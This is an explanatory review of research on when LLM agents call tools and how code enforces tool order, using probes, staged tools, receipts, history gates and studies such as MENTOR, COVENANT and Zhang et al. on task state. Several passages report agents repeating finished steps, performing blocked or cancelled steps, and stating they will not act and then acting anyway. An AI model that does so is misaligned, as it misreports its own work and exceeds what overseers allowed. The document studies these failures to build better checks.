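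A model that cut its tool calls sensibly would keep almost all of them on hard tasks, because the models can rarely solve those alone. The prompt "Only if necessary" is meant to produce this but changed very little. "Expensive, use sparingly" removed more calls from easy tasks than from hard ones, but it also removed many that the models needed. It gives the model a reason to call less often without helping it tell which calls are worth making. Qwen3-14B lost 27 points on hard tasks with this prompt. Llama-3.3-70B, however, made fewer calls with no real loss of accuracy, perhaps because it had been making so many before.

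Even when the prompt banned tool calls outright, Llama-3.1-8B made 639 of them on the 450 chained tasks, so a developer who wants no calls should set tool choice to `none` or leave the tools out of the request.

### Asking the model to reason first

Sun and colleagues then told the models to write out whether they needed a tool before acting, which helped some of them. When the prompt also described tools as expensive, Qwen3-14B lost 10 points on hard tasks instead of 27. With the same combination, Qwen3-1.7B scored 60.6% on the chained tasks with 175 calls, compared with 21.2% and 1,180 calls by default, apparently because its default calls had been lowering its score overall.

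With the same request, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the single questions fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models wrote that they would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. Adding "mandatory" didn't help. With both instructions, Llama-3.1-8B made 9 calls on 2,250 tasks and Llama-3.3-70B made none.

One possible explanation is that a reply that starts as prose tends to continue as prose. Llama-3.1-8B also made fewer calls when the researchers started its reply with a sentence about needing a tool than when they started it with the opening of the call. A developer who adds "think about whether you need the tool" to a prompt should check the log for calls that the model described but didn't make.

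### Reading the need from the model's activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to start its reply. Sun and colleagues investigated whether these activations already indicate that a task needs a tool.

They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. First, they had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools. If the model failed a task, they labeled it as needing a tool. The probe then learned one weight for each activation, so that a weighted sum separates the two groups:

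```
p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

x = the activations at the last token, from all layers
w = the learned weights
b = a learned constant
p = the estimated probability that the task needs a tool
```

For the smallest model, x contains 59,392 numbers. Training takes seconds on an ordinary processor and leaves the model itself unchanged.

On the 2,250 test questions, the probes reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The probes worked about as well on the Llama models as on the others, even though the Llama models had failed badly when asked to reason.

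The paper's title takes this as evidence that agents "already know" when to call tools, which goes a little further than the result because a probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses. The probe may also partly detect how hard a task looks, from cues such as an 11-digit number or an unfamiliar name. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Using it gave 82.2% accuracy at a similar number of calls, compared with 84.8% for the original probe. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't rule out such cues.

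The signal carried over to other tasks, though less strongly. Without retraining, the probe had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 on the factual search questions.

### Writing the verdict into the reply

The remedy, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe's output to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply. If p is below a chosen threshold, the program writes "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it writes "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and may still do the opposite. Raising the threshold discourages more calls.

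With the threshold at 0.5, the models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, though results varied widely. Sun and colleagues give 48% on their project page, which matches the average drop of 0.48 calls per task. Because the models made more than one call per task by default, a drop of 0.48 calls is less than 48%.

| Model | Accuracy: default | Accuracy: Probe&Prefill | Change in calls |
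|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | −34% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10 points. Llama-3.3-70B gained 5, but the probe probably contributed little to that gain. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.9, so that most replies began by declining a tool, the 70B model still made 2,804 calls and scored 89.2%. It seems to have benefited from having an opening sentence, whether that sentence accepted or declined a tool.

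The method works more convincingly on Qwen3-4B, where Sun and colleagues compared it with simpler signals. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% when they instead asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools and used its answer to choose the opening sentence. Fine-tuning the model on 900 or 6,000 examples of good decisions raised its accuracy slightly but didn't reduce its calls much, if at all.

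### Compared with forcing every first call

Forcing a tool call stops a model from skipping calls, whether or not they are needed. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs. They compared the models' answers when they could not search the web, when they had to, and when they chose whether to. They also calculated the best possible score by taking the better of the no-search and forced-search answers to each question, which a developer could do only in hindsight.

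| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

All seven models scored at least as well when forced to search as when they could choose. Mistral never searched when it had the choice. GPT-5.5 chose to search for 32% of the questions and scored almost the same as when it searched every time, so forcing it would mostly have added cost. Searching can also make an answer worse, which is why the hindsight score is higher than the forced-search score. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching lowered the factual accuracy score on 32% of the 150 questions it already answered well without searching.

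Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on activations. These were generally better than the model's own statements at predicting whether the model needed help, but they couldn't reliably predict whether a search would help.

A probe is therefore useful for optional calls that are slow or expensive, provided the developer runs the model and can read its activations. It's a poor fit for required calls, because it predicts whether the model would get the answer wrong without the tool, and a rule may require the call even when the model would get it right. Maria's case would probably count as needing a lookup, since no model would have her payment history without one. But if the shop also required the agent to record her consent before a refund, the model could decide the refund correctly without recording anything, so the probe would mark the recording call as unnecessary.

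### How one verb flips the decision

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* traces the effect of changing one word of a prompt through the model, mainly in Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The model's reply starts with a special marker if it calls a tool and with ordinary text if it doesn't, so the first token shows the decision.

The model had one tool, `write_file`, and a programming task. One request began "Save the function body in solve.py", and the other request in the pair began "Explore the function body in solve.py". The model called the tool when the verb was one such as "save", "write" or "build", and replied in text when it was one such as "explore", "discuss" or "review". The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the verb had this effect, so the perfect split between the two groups is a result of how they selected the pairs.

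Discussing a function doesn't require writing a file, so it made sense for the model not to call a file-writing tool. The available tool also affected how often the model made a call. The word "review" led to a call in 4% of cases when the only tool wrote files and in 100% when the tool submitted reviews.

The rest of the prompt also affects how likely the model is to call a tool. The researchers removed parts of the system prompt and measured the probability of a call for neutral verbs, such as "handle" and "process", and for analysis verbs, such as "discuss".

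| System prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool's definition | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Without the instructions for formatting a call | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Only the formatting instructions | 1.00 | 0.995 |

In the last row, the model almost always started a call even though the prompt defined no tool. The formatting instructions alone strongly bias the model toward calling, and the tool's definition makes the decision depend more on the content of the request. Greetings and unrelated questions didn't trigger calls even with the complete prompt.

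### Changing the decision without changing the prompt

The researchers then took the activations at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and subtracted those for each analysis request from those for its paired request. The average of these differences is the tool-call vector, which represents the change from "discuss" to "write" inside the model. On 200 pairs not used to compute the vector, adding it to the activations turned every text reply into a tool call, and subtracting it turned every tool call into text, without any change to the prompt.

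The researchers derived the vector from coding tasks, but it also worked for web searches, database queries and emails after they adjusted its length. Its effect was weaker in long simulated customer-service conversations, where the model had 16 to 43 tools. There, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied with text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5%.

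To learn how analysis verbs affect the decision to call a tool, the researchers broke several layers' output into 655,360 features, patterns of activity that each respond to particular kinds of text. Many of the features that responded to analysis verbs made a call less likely. One was associated with words such as "none", "neither" and "nowhere". Switching off the five strongest raised the share of analysis requests that led to a call from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off five comparable features chosen at random had no such effect. So the model seems to tend to call a tool when given one with a task, and words like "discuss" seem to weaken that tendency. That would fit the surplus calls in When2Tool, although easy arithmetic questions contain no such verbs.

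Six other models, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. These experiments test only whether the model starts a call, not whether it picks the right tool, fills in the right arguments or completes the task.

### Wording shifts a probability

The two lines of research suggest a simplified picture in which an instruction raises or lowers the score of the tokens that begin a call. If the model has only two options, a call and plain text, the effect on the probability p of a call is

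```
p / (1 − p)  is multiplied by  e^shift
```

Suppose a model calls a tool on 60% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones, and the instruction "use sparingly" lowers the score by 2 on both. The rates fall to about 17% and 55%. The instruction removes many needed calls, even though the model still calls the tool more often on hard tasks. When2Tool found roughly this pattern.

Suppose the shop's agent looks up the account 95% of the time, and a better instruction raises the lookup's score by 2. The rate rises to 99.3%, so the agent skips about 7 lookups in 1,000 instead of 50. No finite shift can raise the rate to 100%, but forcing the call does, because it gives the alternatives a probability of zero.

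Real instructions don't shift every request by the same amount, as the search questions showed. It is also less certain how a model decides when it reasons before acting, because it may change course several times before the point where a call could begin. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before acting, and outside researchers can't inspect its activations to see where it makes the decision.

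## How can code enforce the steps after the first?

Forcing the first call doesn't control the second. Suppose the shop forces `look_up_account`, the record shows Maria's single payment of $48, and the program returns tool choice to `auto`. The model can still refund the $48, refund some other account, or tell Maria the money is on its way. To force the second call too, the program would have to use the record to choose between calls, such as `issue_refund` if there are two payments and `send_reply` if there is one.

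A program can control these later steps in four main ways. It can offer only the tools allowed at the current stage, make a later tool require a value that an earlier one returns, check each proposed call against the history, or run the sequence itself and use the model only for judgments.

### Offering different tools at each stage

The shop could divide the conversation into stages, with code deciding when to move on.

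| Stage | Tools on offer | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Find the account | `look_up_account`, `ask_for_email` | The lookup returns a record |
| Duplicate payment found | `issue_refund` | The refund succeeds |
| No duplicate, or refund done | `send_reply` | The customer has the reply |

Maria's record has no duplicate payment, so her conversation never reaches the stage with a refund tool. `ask_for_email` sends a fixed sentence, which means the agent can't promise her anything before the lookup. The shop would have to handle questions about opening hours some other way. A model may still write a call to a tool from an earlier stage, so the program has to reject calls to any tool that isn't on the current list.

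*Beyond IVR* tested staging on JourneyBench, its set of 703 simulated support conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. One agent got all the tools and a single prompt containing the whole procedure as if-then statements. The other got one step at a time, and code replaced its prompt and tools after each tool result. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of arguments the agent got right.

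| Model | Whole procedure in one prompt | One stage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

These are all older models. Staging made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score when the customer gave every detail and the tools worked (0.871 with one prompt, 0.873 with stages). It raised the score from 0.511 to 0.857 when a tool failed, and from 0.309 to 0.530 when the customer left something out. Agents with the single prompt often carried on without the missing information, whereas the staged agents stopped. The staged agents had both a shorter prompt and fewer tools, so the test can't separate the two effects.

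Staging is awkward on models whose tool list should stay fixed, such as Claude Fable 5.2. With OpenAI's models, the list of allowed tools avoids the problem.

### Requiring a value that only the lookup returns

The shop can also make `issue_refund` depend on the lookup by having the lookup return a random string that the refund tool requires. Programmers usually call this string a token, but calling it a "receipt" avoids confusion with the text tokens a model writes.

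```
look_up_account(email):
    record  = find the account for email
    receipt = new random string
    save receipt with record.account and this conversation
    return record, receipt

issue_refund(receipt, payment):
    if receipt is not saved for this conversation:   refuse
    if payment is not in the receipt's account:      refuse
    refund payment
```

If the receipt string is long enough, the model has almost no chance of inventing a valid one. An account number would be weaker, because Maria may have typed hers into the message and the model could pass it on without looking anything up. Copying the receipt should be easy, as copying the code word was in Microsoft's test. But the tool's description shouldn't contain an example receipt, because *Beyond IVR* found that agents used example values from tool descriptions, such as a credit score of 700 when the user had given 720.

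The receipt proves that the lookup ran, but the model can still ignore the record. The lookup could prevent this by returning a receipt only for each duplicate payment it finds. Maria's record would then come without a receipt, and any attempt to refund her would fail.

Receipts are most useful when the tools run on separate servers, because the refund service can check a receipt without seeing the conversation. A single program that runs every tool can track the lookups itself.

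### A gate that checks the history

A gate for the shop needs to store only the accounts that the agent has found so far.

```
found = empty set

for each reply from the model:
    for each call in reply:
        if call is issue_refund and call.account is not in found:
            return "Blocked. Look up this account first."
        otherwise run the call
    add the accounts that this reply looked up to found
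```

The last line comes after the inner loop so that the gate also blocks a refund requested in the same reply as the lookup.

The set stores the accounts that were looked up, rather than a single yes or no, so looking up Maria's account doesn't permit a refund to someone else. MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' system for building gates from written manuals, makes the same distinction for travel bookings, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

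*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes gates like this mathematically, as security automata. In one example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and checks each step before the program takes it. Reading a file moves the automaton to the second state, which has no transition for sending, so it stops the program if the program then tries to send. The shop's gate works the same way, except that it blocks the refund in the first state and allows it in the second.

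Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL expresses such rules in temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events. The first line below is one of its examples, and the second is the shop's rule in the same notation.

```
G (search → F cite)
(not issue_refund) W look_up_account
```

G means "at every point" and F means "now or at some later point", so under the first rule a citation must eventually follow every search. W means "weak until", so no refund can happen until a lookup does, and if there is never a lookup, there can never be a refund.

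### Why a gate can't make a call happen

The gate can enforce the refund rule but not the citation rule. An agent breaks the refund rule the moment it proposes a refund without a lookup, and the gate can refuse that call. An agent that has searched without citing anything hasn't broken the citation rule yet, because it may still cite something later. The gate can't enforce "Always look up the account" for the same reason, since the agent's next call could always be the lookup.

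Schneider proved that a monitor which only watches a program's steps and stops it can enforce nothing but safety properties. For such a rule R, every run that breaks it must do so at some identifiable step:

```
if run s breaks R, then there is a step i such that
(the first i steps of s) + (any continuation) also breaks R
```

In his example from online commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service. But it can't guarantee that the seller provides the service, because the seller may do nothing.

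Enforcing "always look up" therefore requires something other than refusal. The program can force the call through the tool-choice setting, make the call itself, or check for the lookup before accepting the agent's final answer.

In *Edit automata* (2005), Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can drop an unwanted action and let the program continue, or insert actions that the program didn't take. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), insertion allows a monitor to enforce some rules that require an event to happen. A shop program inserts an action in this way when it runs the lookup on the agent's behalf.

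A gate before the final answer can enforce "always look up" as the rule "never finish without a lookup". Anand and colleagues treat finishing as a call named `done` and refuse it while any obligation remains open. They also limit the number of calls, since an agent that never did the lookup would otherwise go on forever. The shop could pass a conversation that reached the limit to a person.

Code can enforce a deadline in a similar way. If the rule is "look up the account within the first three calls" and the first two calls didn't include the lookup, the gate can refuse any other third call, although the agent may still stop after two. The deadline has to count steps rather than seconds because, as Schneider notes, a monitor can't stop time from passing.

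### Letting the program run the sequence

The fourth way takes the choice of steps away from the model.

```
email = ask_model("Which email address does the customer give?", message)
if email is null:
    send the fixed request for an address and stop

record = look_up_account(email)
claim  = ask_model("Does the customer report a double charge?", message)

if claim is "yes" and record has a duplicate payment:
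    outcome = issue_refund(the duplicate)
else:
    outcome = "no refund"

send_reply(ask_model("Explain the outcome.", message, record, outcome))
```

The model has no tools here and only reads the message, classifies the complaint and writes the reply, so it can't skip the lookup or issue a refund that the record doesn't support. It can still misread the address or write something false in the reply. If Maria also wants to change her delivery address, the program has no branch for that.

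Qi and colleagues, who argue for this design, built an agent that operates a desktop computer, in which code runs the loop and Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes the judgments. It completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents, with a limit of 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% with a limit of 100 steps. The two agents ran on different software, so the fixed sequence may account for only part of the gap. This design also lets developers test the program like any other, by replacing the model's answer with a fixed one and checking what the code does next.

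Writing such a program by hand for every procedure is slow. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) generates the sequence from the written instructions. A compiler uses a language model to interpret each passage and turns the instructions into a graph of steps and branches. A controller then shows the agent one step at a time, checks the result, and moves on only if the result passes. If the result fails, the agent gets the reasons and another try. The run stops after too many failures.

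### Blocking with a warning, or ending the run

When a gate refuses a call, the program has to decide what happens next. Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses with no gate at all, using the arithmetic tools and long procedures described earlier. They measured a compliance score, which gives each rule a weight:

```
score = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)
```

Under these weights, the shop might have three rules: the lookup comes before the reply (weight 3.0), there is exactly one lookup (3.0), and the lookup uses the customer's address (1.5). A run that looks up the wrong address once and then replies would score 1 − 1.5/7.5 = 0.8. A run without a lookup would break all three rules and score 0. An average of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of runs followed every rule.

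In the "block and warn" setting, the gate blocked a call that broke a rule and returned the reason, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged, which agents rarely did. In the "soft block" setting, the gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Each model had 360 runs per setting.

| Model | No gate | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
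| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models and slightly lowered it for the two that had scored highest without a gate. Soft block was the worst setting for three models by these figures, although the number given in the paper's text is four. Ending a run also cancels all remaining required steps, which probably explains the drop for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

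Average compliance across the models was 0.76 without a gate and 0.85 with warnings, but the share of correct answers rose by only about 2 percentage points. Some of the compliance gain may be automatic, because calls the gate blocks never run.

The same score can also be used to train a model. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short procedures, with compliance as half of the reward. On the full benchmark, its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its correct answers from 13% to 57%, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. It also improved on two kinds of procedure they had left out of training. One kind, with nested loops and branches, stayed at 0% correct. Training, like better wording, makes compliance more likely but doesn't replace a gate.

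### Adding guidance to the gate

PolicyGuide, MENTOR and COVENANT refuse calls and also tell the agent what to do next. The table compares each with an agent that relied on its prompt instead.

| System and test | Prompt alone | With the system | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuide, airline | 46.0% | 62.0% | Tasks solved in all four attempts |
| PolicyGuide, retail | 59.6% | 61.4% | Same |
| PolicyGuide, telecom | 19.3% | 61.4% | Same |
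| MENTOR, company purchasing | 62% | 77% | Tasks with all five runs compliant |
| MENTOR, retail | 21% | 40% | Same |
| MENTOR, airline | 34% | 61% | Same |
| COVENANT, seven kinds of task | 43.2% | 73.1% | Runs that passed the benchmark's own check |

The PolicyGuide figures are for GPT-5.4 and the MENTOR figures are for GPT-5.4 mini. The COVENANT figures combine 25 pairings of an agent program with a model, and every pairing improved. The best pairing went from 50.0% to 83.3%.

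PolicyGuide helped most in telecom, where Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in airline and retail. The small gain in retail wasn't statistically significant. They also tested an earlier system, PolicyGuard, which checks only proposed changes to an account. In telecom it reached 20.2%, barely above the prompt alone. Much of the work there is telling customers what to try on their own phones, so PolicyGuard often has no account change to check.

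Kang and colleagues also put PolicyGuide's graph of the procedure into the agent's own prompt and removed the second model that tracks progress. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the agent solved 32.5% of them in all four attempts, compared with 25.0% without the graph and 67.5% with the full system. In retail, adding the graph to the prompt lowered the rate from 57.5% to 35.0%. Showing the agent its procedure was no substitute for tracking its progress with a second model, which costs about $0.40 per conversation.

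At each point, MENTOR works out which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. When it blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call, with arguments filled in. This feedback seems to help. With Gemma 4 as the retail agent, 16% of tasks had five compliant runs without a guard, between 19% and 21% with three other guards, and 40% with MENTOR. Under the other guards, agents often kept repeating the blocked call.

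For weaker open-weight models, Anand and colleagues can also apply the rules during generation, by masking the tokens of forbidden calls and raising the probability of helpful ones. With this method, Llama 3.1, which sometimes failed to act on written advice, improved from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

COVENANT's results are harder to attribute. Wang and colleagues ran four versions of one agent on 85 cases. The plain agent passed 40.0%. Limiting it to actions whose preconditions held raised this to 42.4%, letting the controller choose the path raised it to 70.6%, and checking each result raised it to 74.1%. This suggests that control of the path helped most, although the comparison mixes two versions of the software. The connections to two of the three benchmarks also included benchmark-specific code that tidied up arguments and repaired proposed calls. One of the largest gains, 47 points, came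 on argument-formatting tasks, where such code could have helped directly. Runs also took longer, at 360 seconds instead of 145.

### When the written rules are wrong

A gate that refused every call would satisfy every "never" rule, so a low number of violations isn't enough to show that a gate works well. Kang and colleagues' airline tasks were used to test ToolGuard, which turns a policy into fixed code checks. With ToolGuard, the agent's success rate rose from 86.5% to 96.9% when it was supposed to refuse a change, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% when the change was allowed. Its overall success rate fell from 64.0% to 57.5%.

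COVENANT also did worse on airline tasks, by 4 points. In one task, the agent had to cancel every reservation that met a condition. The compiled procedure had no explicit way to repeat the step, and agents often cancelled one reservation and stopped. Of the 25 pairings, 24 passed this task without COVENANT and failed it with COVENANT. The controller had removed a judgment that the model was making correctly on its own.

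AgentLTL's shorthand `Before(look_up_account, issue_refund)` requires both calls to happen, as well as requiring the lookup to come first. Using it for the shop would mark down every conversation that correctly ends without a refund, including Maria's.

A rule can also be too easy to satisfy. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where certain functions were defined in public code and required every name, path and number in the answer to appear in a tool result. They then tried a prompt that told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of answers that met the requirement rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the increase came from refusals, which passed because they contained no names to check. The share of answers that were both correct and fully supported by tool results rose only from 0% to 3.4%.

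Translating a manual automatically doesn't remove these problems. In MENTOR, Claude Opus 5 writes the rules, and the system compares them with test cases drawn from the same manual. Agreement suggests that the rules are right but doesn't prove it. Compliance fell when weaker models wrote the rules. MENTOR also needs a language model during each run to interpret free-text tool results. It checks tool calls but not what the agent writes to people.

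Someone who knows the system also has to list every action that a rule should cover. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending one. The shop's refund rule would need to cover store credit, vouchers and free replacements as well as `issue_refund`. Somebody also has to update the rule whenever the shop adds a tool or changes its policy, because the gate will otherwise keep enforcing the old policy without exception.

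Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. If the gate ends the run after the shop's agent has cancelled an order but before it has issued the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The developer can combine two steps that belong together into one tool that either completes both or undoes the first.

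## What changes when the same task record is shown, turned into instructions or enforced?

An accurate record of finished and blocked steps makes some agents more reliable, and a direct instruction drawn from that record usually helps more. Having the program also refuse forbidden steps can help further, but it can make results worse when the program interprets a request incorrectly. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found this in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* by keeping the model, the task and its rules fixed and changing only how strongly the record acted on the agent. Many workflow systems change the prompt, the tools and the checks together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

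### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a forced first call with a prompt instruction on the same task. Wu and colleagues compared forcing models to search with letting them choose, but not with telling them to search. Sun and colleagues varied the prompt from "mandatory" to a ban, but did not test a forced call. Elkoussy and Perez tested a gate that blocked wrong calls but did not force any. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Feature request* wrote that an instruction to call a planning tool first can't give the hard guarantee that a tool-choice setting does, but offered no measurements.

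The closest test is in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. Three small models answered questions about molecules, such as how many heavy atoms one contains, and had tools that returned the answers. In one condition, the program rejected the first answer given without a tool call, then accepted whatever the model did next. In another, the program let the model choose whether to call a tool, but described the same tools in different words. The table shows how often the models called a tool.

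| Model | Original setup | First answer without a call refused | Different tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 99% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 50% | 77% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 91% | 100% |

For two of the three models, the new description had a larger effect than the refusal. But a third description raised Phi-4's rate only to 64%, so a developer can't assume that every rewrite will work. A tool-choice setting that actually forces the call would have reached 100% for every model. The models had to write their calls as lines of plain text. When Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model used their built-in calling format instead, they called a tool for every molecule question without being forced.

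Zhang and colleagues' study is a near substitute for the missing test. It compares text with a mechanism on identical tasks, but the mechanism is a gate, so it can't make an agent act. The study's user also asks for each step, whereas no customer asks the shop's agent for an account lookup. The agents also failed mostly by doing too much. In 128 episodes where it had only a transcript, Qwen3-235B repeated finished steps 70 times, carried out steps that were cancelled (37 times) or blocked (31 times), and left out required steps 35 times.

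### One project, four versions

The agent manages a purchasing project. Its prompt lists steps, such as selecting a vendor and signing an agreement, and the prerequisites for each. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway and changes the prerequisites for some others. Every episode also contains traps. The user asks twice for steps that aren't possible yet, mentions finished steps twice as though they were new, and asks about the cancelled step. One request is a genuine order to redo something.

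The status of a step follows from four rules, applied in order:

```
CANCELLED   if the user has cancelled the step
DONE        if there is a receipt for it
BLOCKED     if a step it depends on is not done
TODO        otherwise
```

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of using this record:

1. **Transcript.** The agent has only the prompt and the conversation, and has to work out the status of each step itself.
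2. **Checklist.** The program adds an accurate list of all steps and their status to every user message.
3. **Instruction.** A separate call to the same model, the matcher, works out which step the user means. The program then adds one line, such as an instruction not to redo a step because it is already done.
4. **Gate.** The agent gets the same instruction, and the program also refuses to record a step that is cancelled, blocked, or finished and not due to be redone.

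In the instruction and gate versions, the model also had to extract the steps and their dependencies from the prompt, and any mistakes it made stayed in the record. The checklist version used the test's own error-free record.

A program does the scoring by checking for exact matches, so no language model is needed. Each request carries a new work order number, and each step has a code that appears only in the prompt. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with both, such as `ref RC-4808/#W1941`. The code identifies the step, and the number shows that this is a new execution and not a mention of an old one.

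An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every permitted request exactly once, including the ordered redo, and does nothing else, so a single mistake fails the whole episode. With the transcript alone, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of the scored turns correctly but succeeded in only 38% of ten-step episodes.

### Repeating a step marked as done

In one episode, the user asks for an insurance certificate at turn 15, and the agent obtains it. At turn 20, the user asks the agent to sort out the delivery insurance and gives a new work order number, but doesn't ask it to redo anything. The agent should confirm that it already has the certificate.

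When the agent sees only the transcript, it records the step a second time. It does the same when given the checklist, which shows the step as done, and its reply says the step is "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed". When given the instruction, it replies that no further action is needed. In the gate version, it cites the old receipt and records nothing new, so the gate has nothing to refuse.

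To find out why agents repeat steps, Zhang and colleagues replayed such requests and changed one thing at a time. The table shows how often the agent recorded the finished step again.

| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 21% | 47% |
| Checklist in the user's message | 10% | 48% |
| Checklist in the system prompt | 21% | 48% |
| "Do not redo" instruction in the user's message | 1% | 34% |
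| The same instruction in the system prompt | 9% | 53% |
| Transcript without the agent's earlier reply | 79% | 91% |

The larger model usually treated the request as a new order. In 42 of 52 repeats, it checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without mentioning that the step had already been done. Removing its earlier reply confirming the step nearly quadrupled the repeats, so the model was relying heavily on that reply.

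In 58 of 103 repeats, the smaller model's output stated that the step was done and that the work would not be recorded again, but then included the line anyway. The model repeated finished steps only 2% of the time when each step required a tool call instead of a line of text. The text results therefore probably overstate how often it would repeat an action in a real system.

### The main results

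The table shows the share of ten-step episodes that succeeded, with 128 episodes in each cell.

| Version | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues ran all versions on the same episodes, so they could compare them episode by episode. For Qwen3-235B without reasoning, each version's improvement over the one above it was statistically significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons. For Qwen3.6-35B, the checklist's gain wasn't significant, but the other two gains were.

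With reasoning, no version was significantly better than the one directly above it. The gate (95%) probably still beats the transcript alone (80%), because their 95% intervals don't overlap. On fifteen-step projects with more dependencies, the scores with reasoning were 63%, 88%, 95% and 93%, and only the checklist's gain over the transcript was significant. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B are separately trained models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between their scores.

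In a second set of episodes, about releasing software, Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 48% at baseline, 44% with the checklist, 78% with the instruction and 93% with the gate. The instruction and the gate helped again, but the checklist didn't.

In an earlier round of ten-step episodes, the gate version used no more tokens than the transcript version, even with a generous allowance for the matcher. The agent answered instructions briefly, so every later request contained less text. The checklist version used 34% more tokens because a new copy of the list stayed in the conversation after every turn.

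The error closest to the shop's problem is carrying out a blocked step too early, like issuing a refund before a lookup. In that earlier round, Qwen3-235B without reasoning made this error in 11% of opportunities with the transcript, 4% with the checklist, 5% with the instruction and almost never with the gate. With fifteen steps, the rates were 6%, 8%, 7% and again almost zero. Telling the agent that a step was blocked worked no better than showing it, and only the gate reliably prevented the error.

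### When a refusal counts as an action

The gate's lead over the instruction partly depends on how the test treats refusals. An agent may write that a step is cancelled and it will take no action, then add the step's code and the new work order number. The main scoring counts this as carrying out the step. The gate discards the line, so the same reply does no harm there.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the episodes without counting such refusals as actions. These are the results for Qwen3-235B without reasoning, with ten steps:

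| Version | Main scoring | Refusals not counted as actions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 50% |
| Checklist | 55% | 79% |
| Instruction | 84% | 90% |
| Gate | 98% | 98% |

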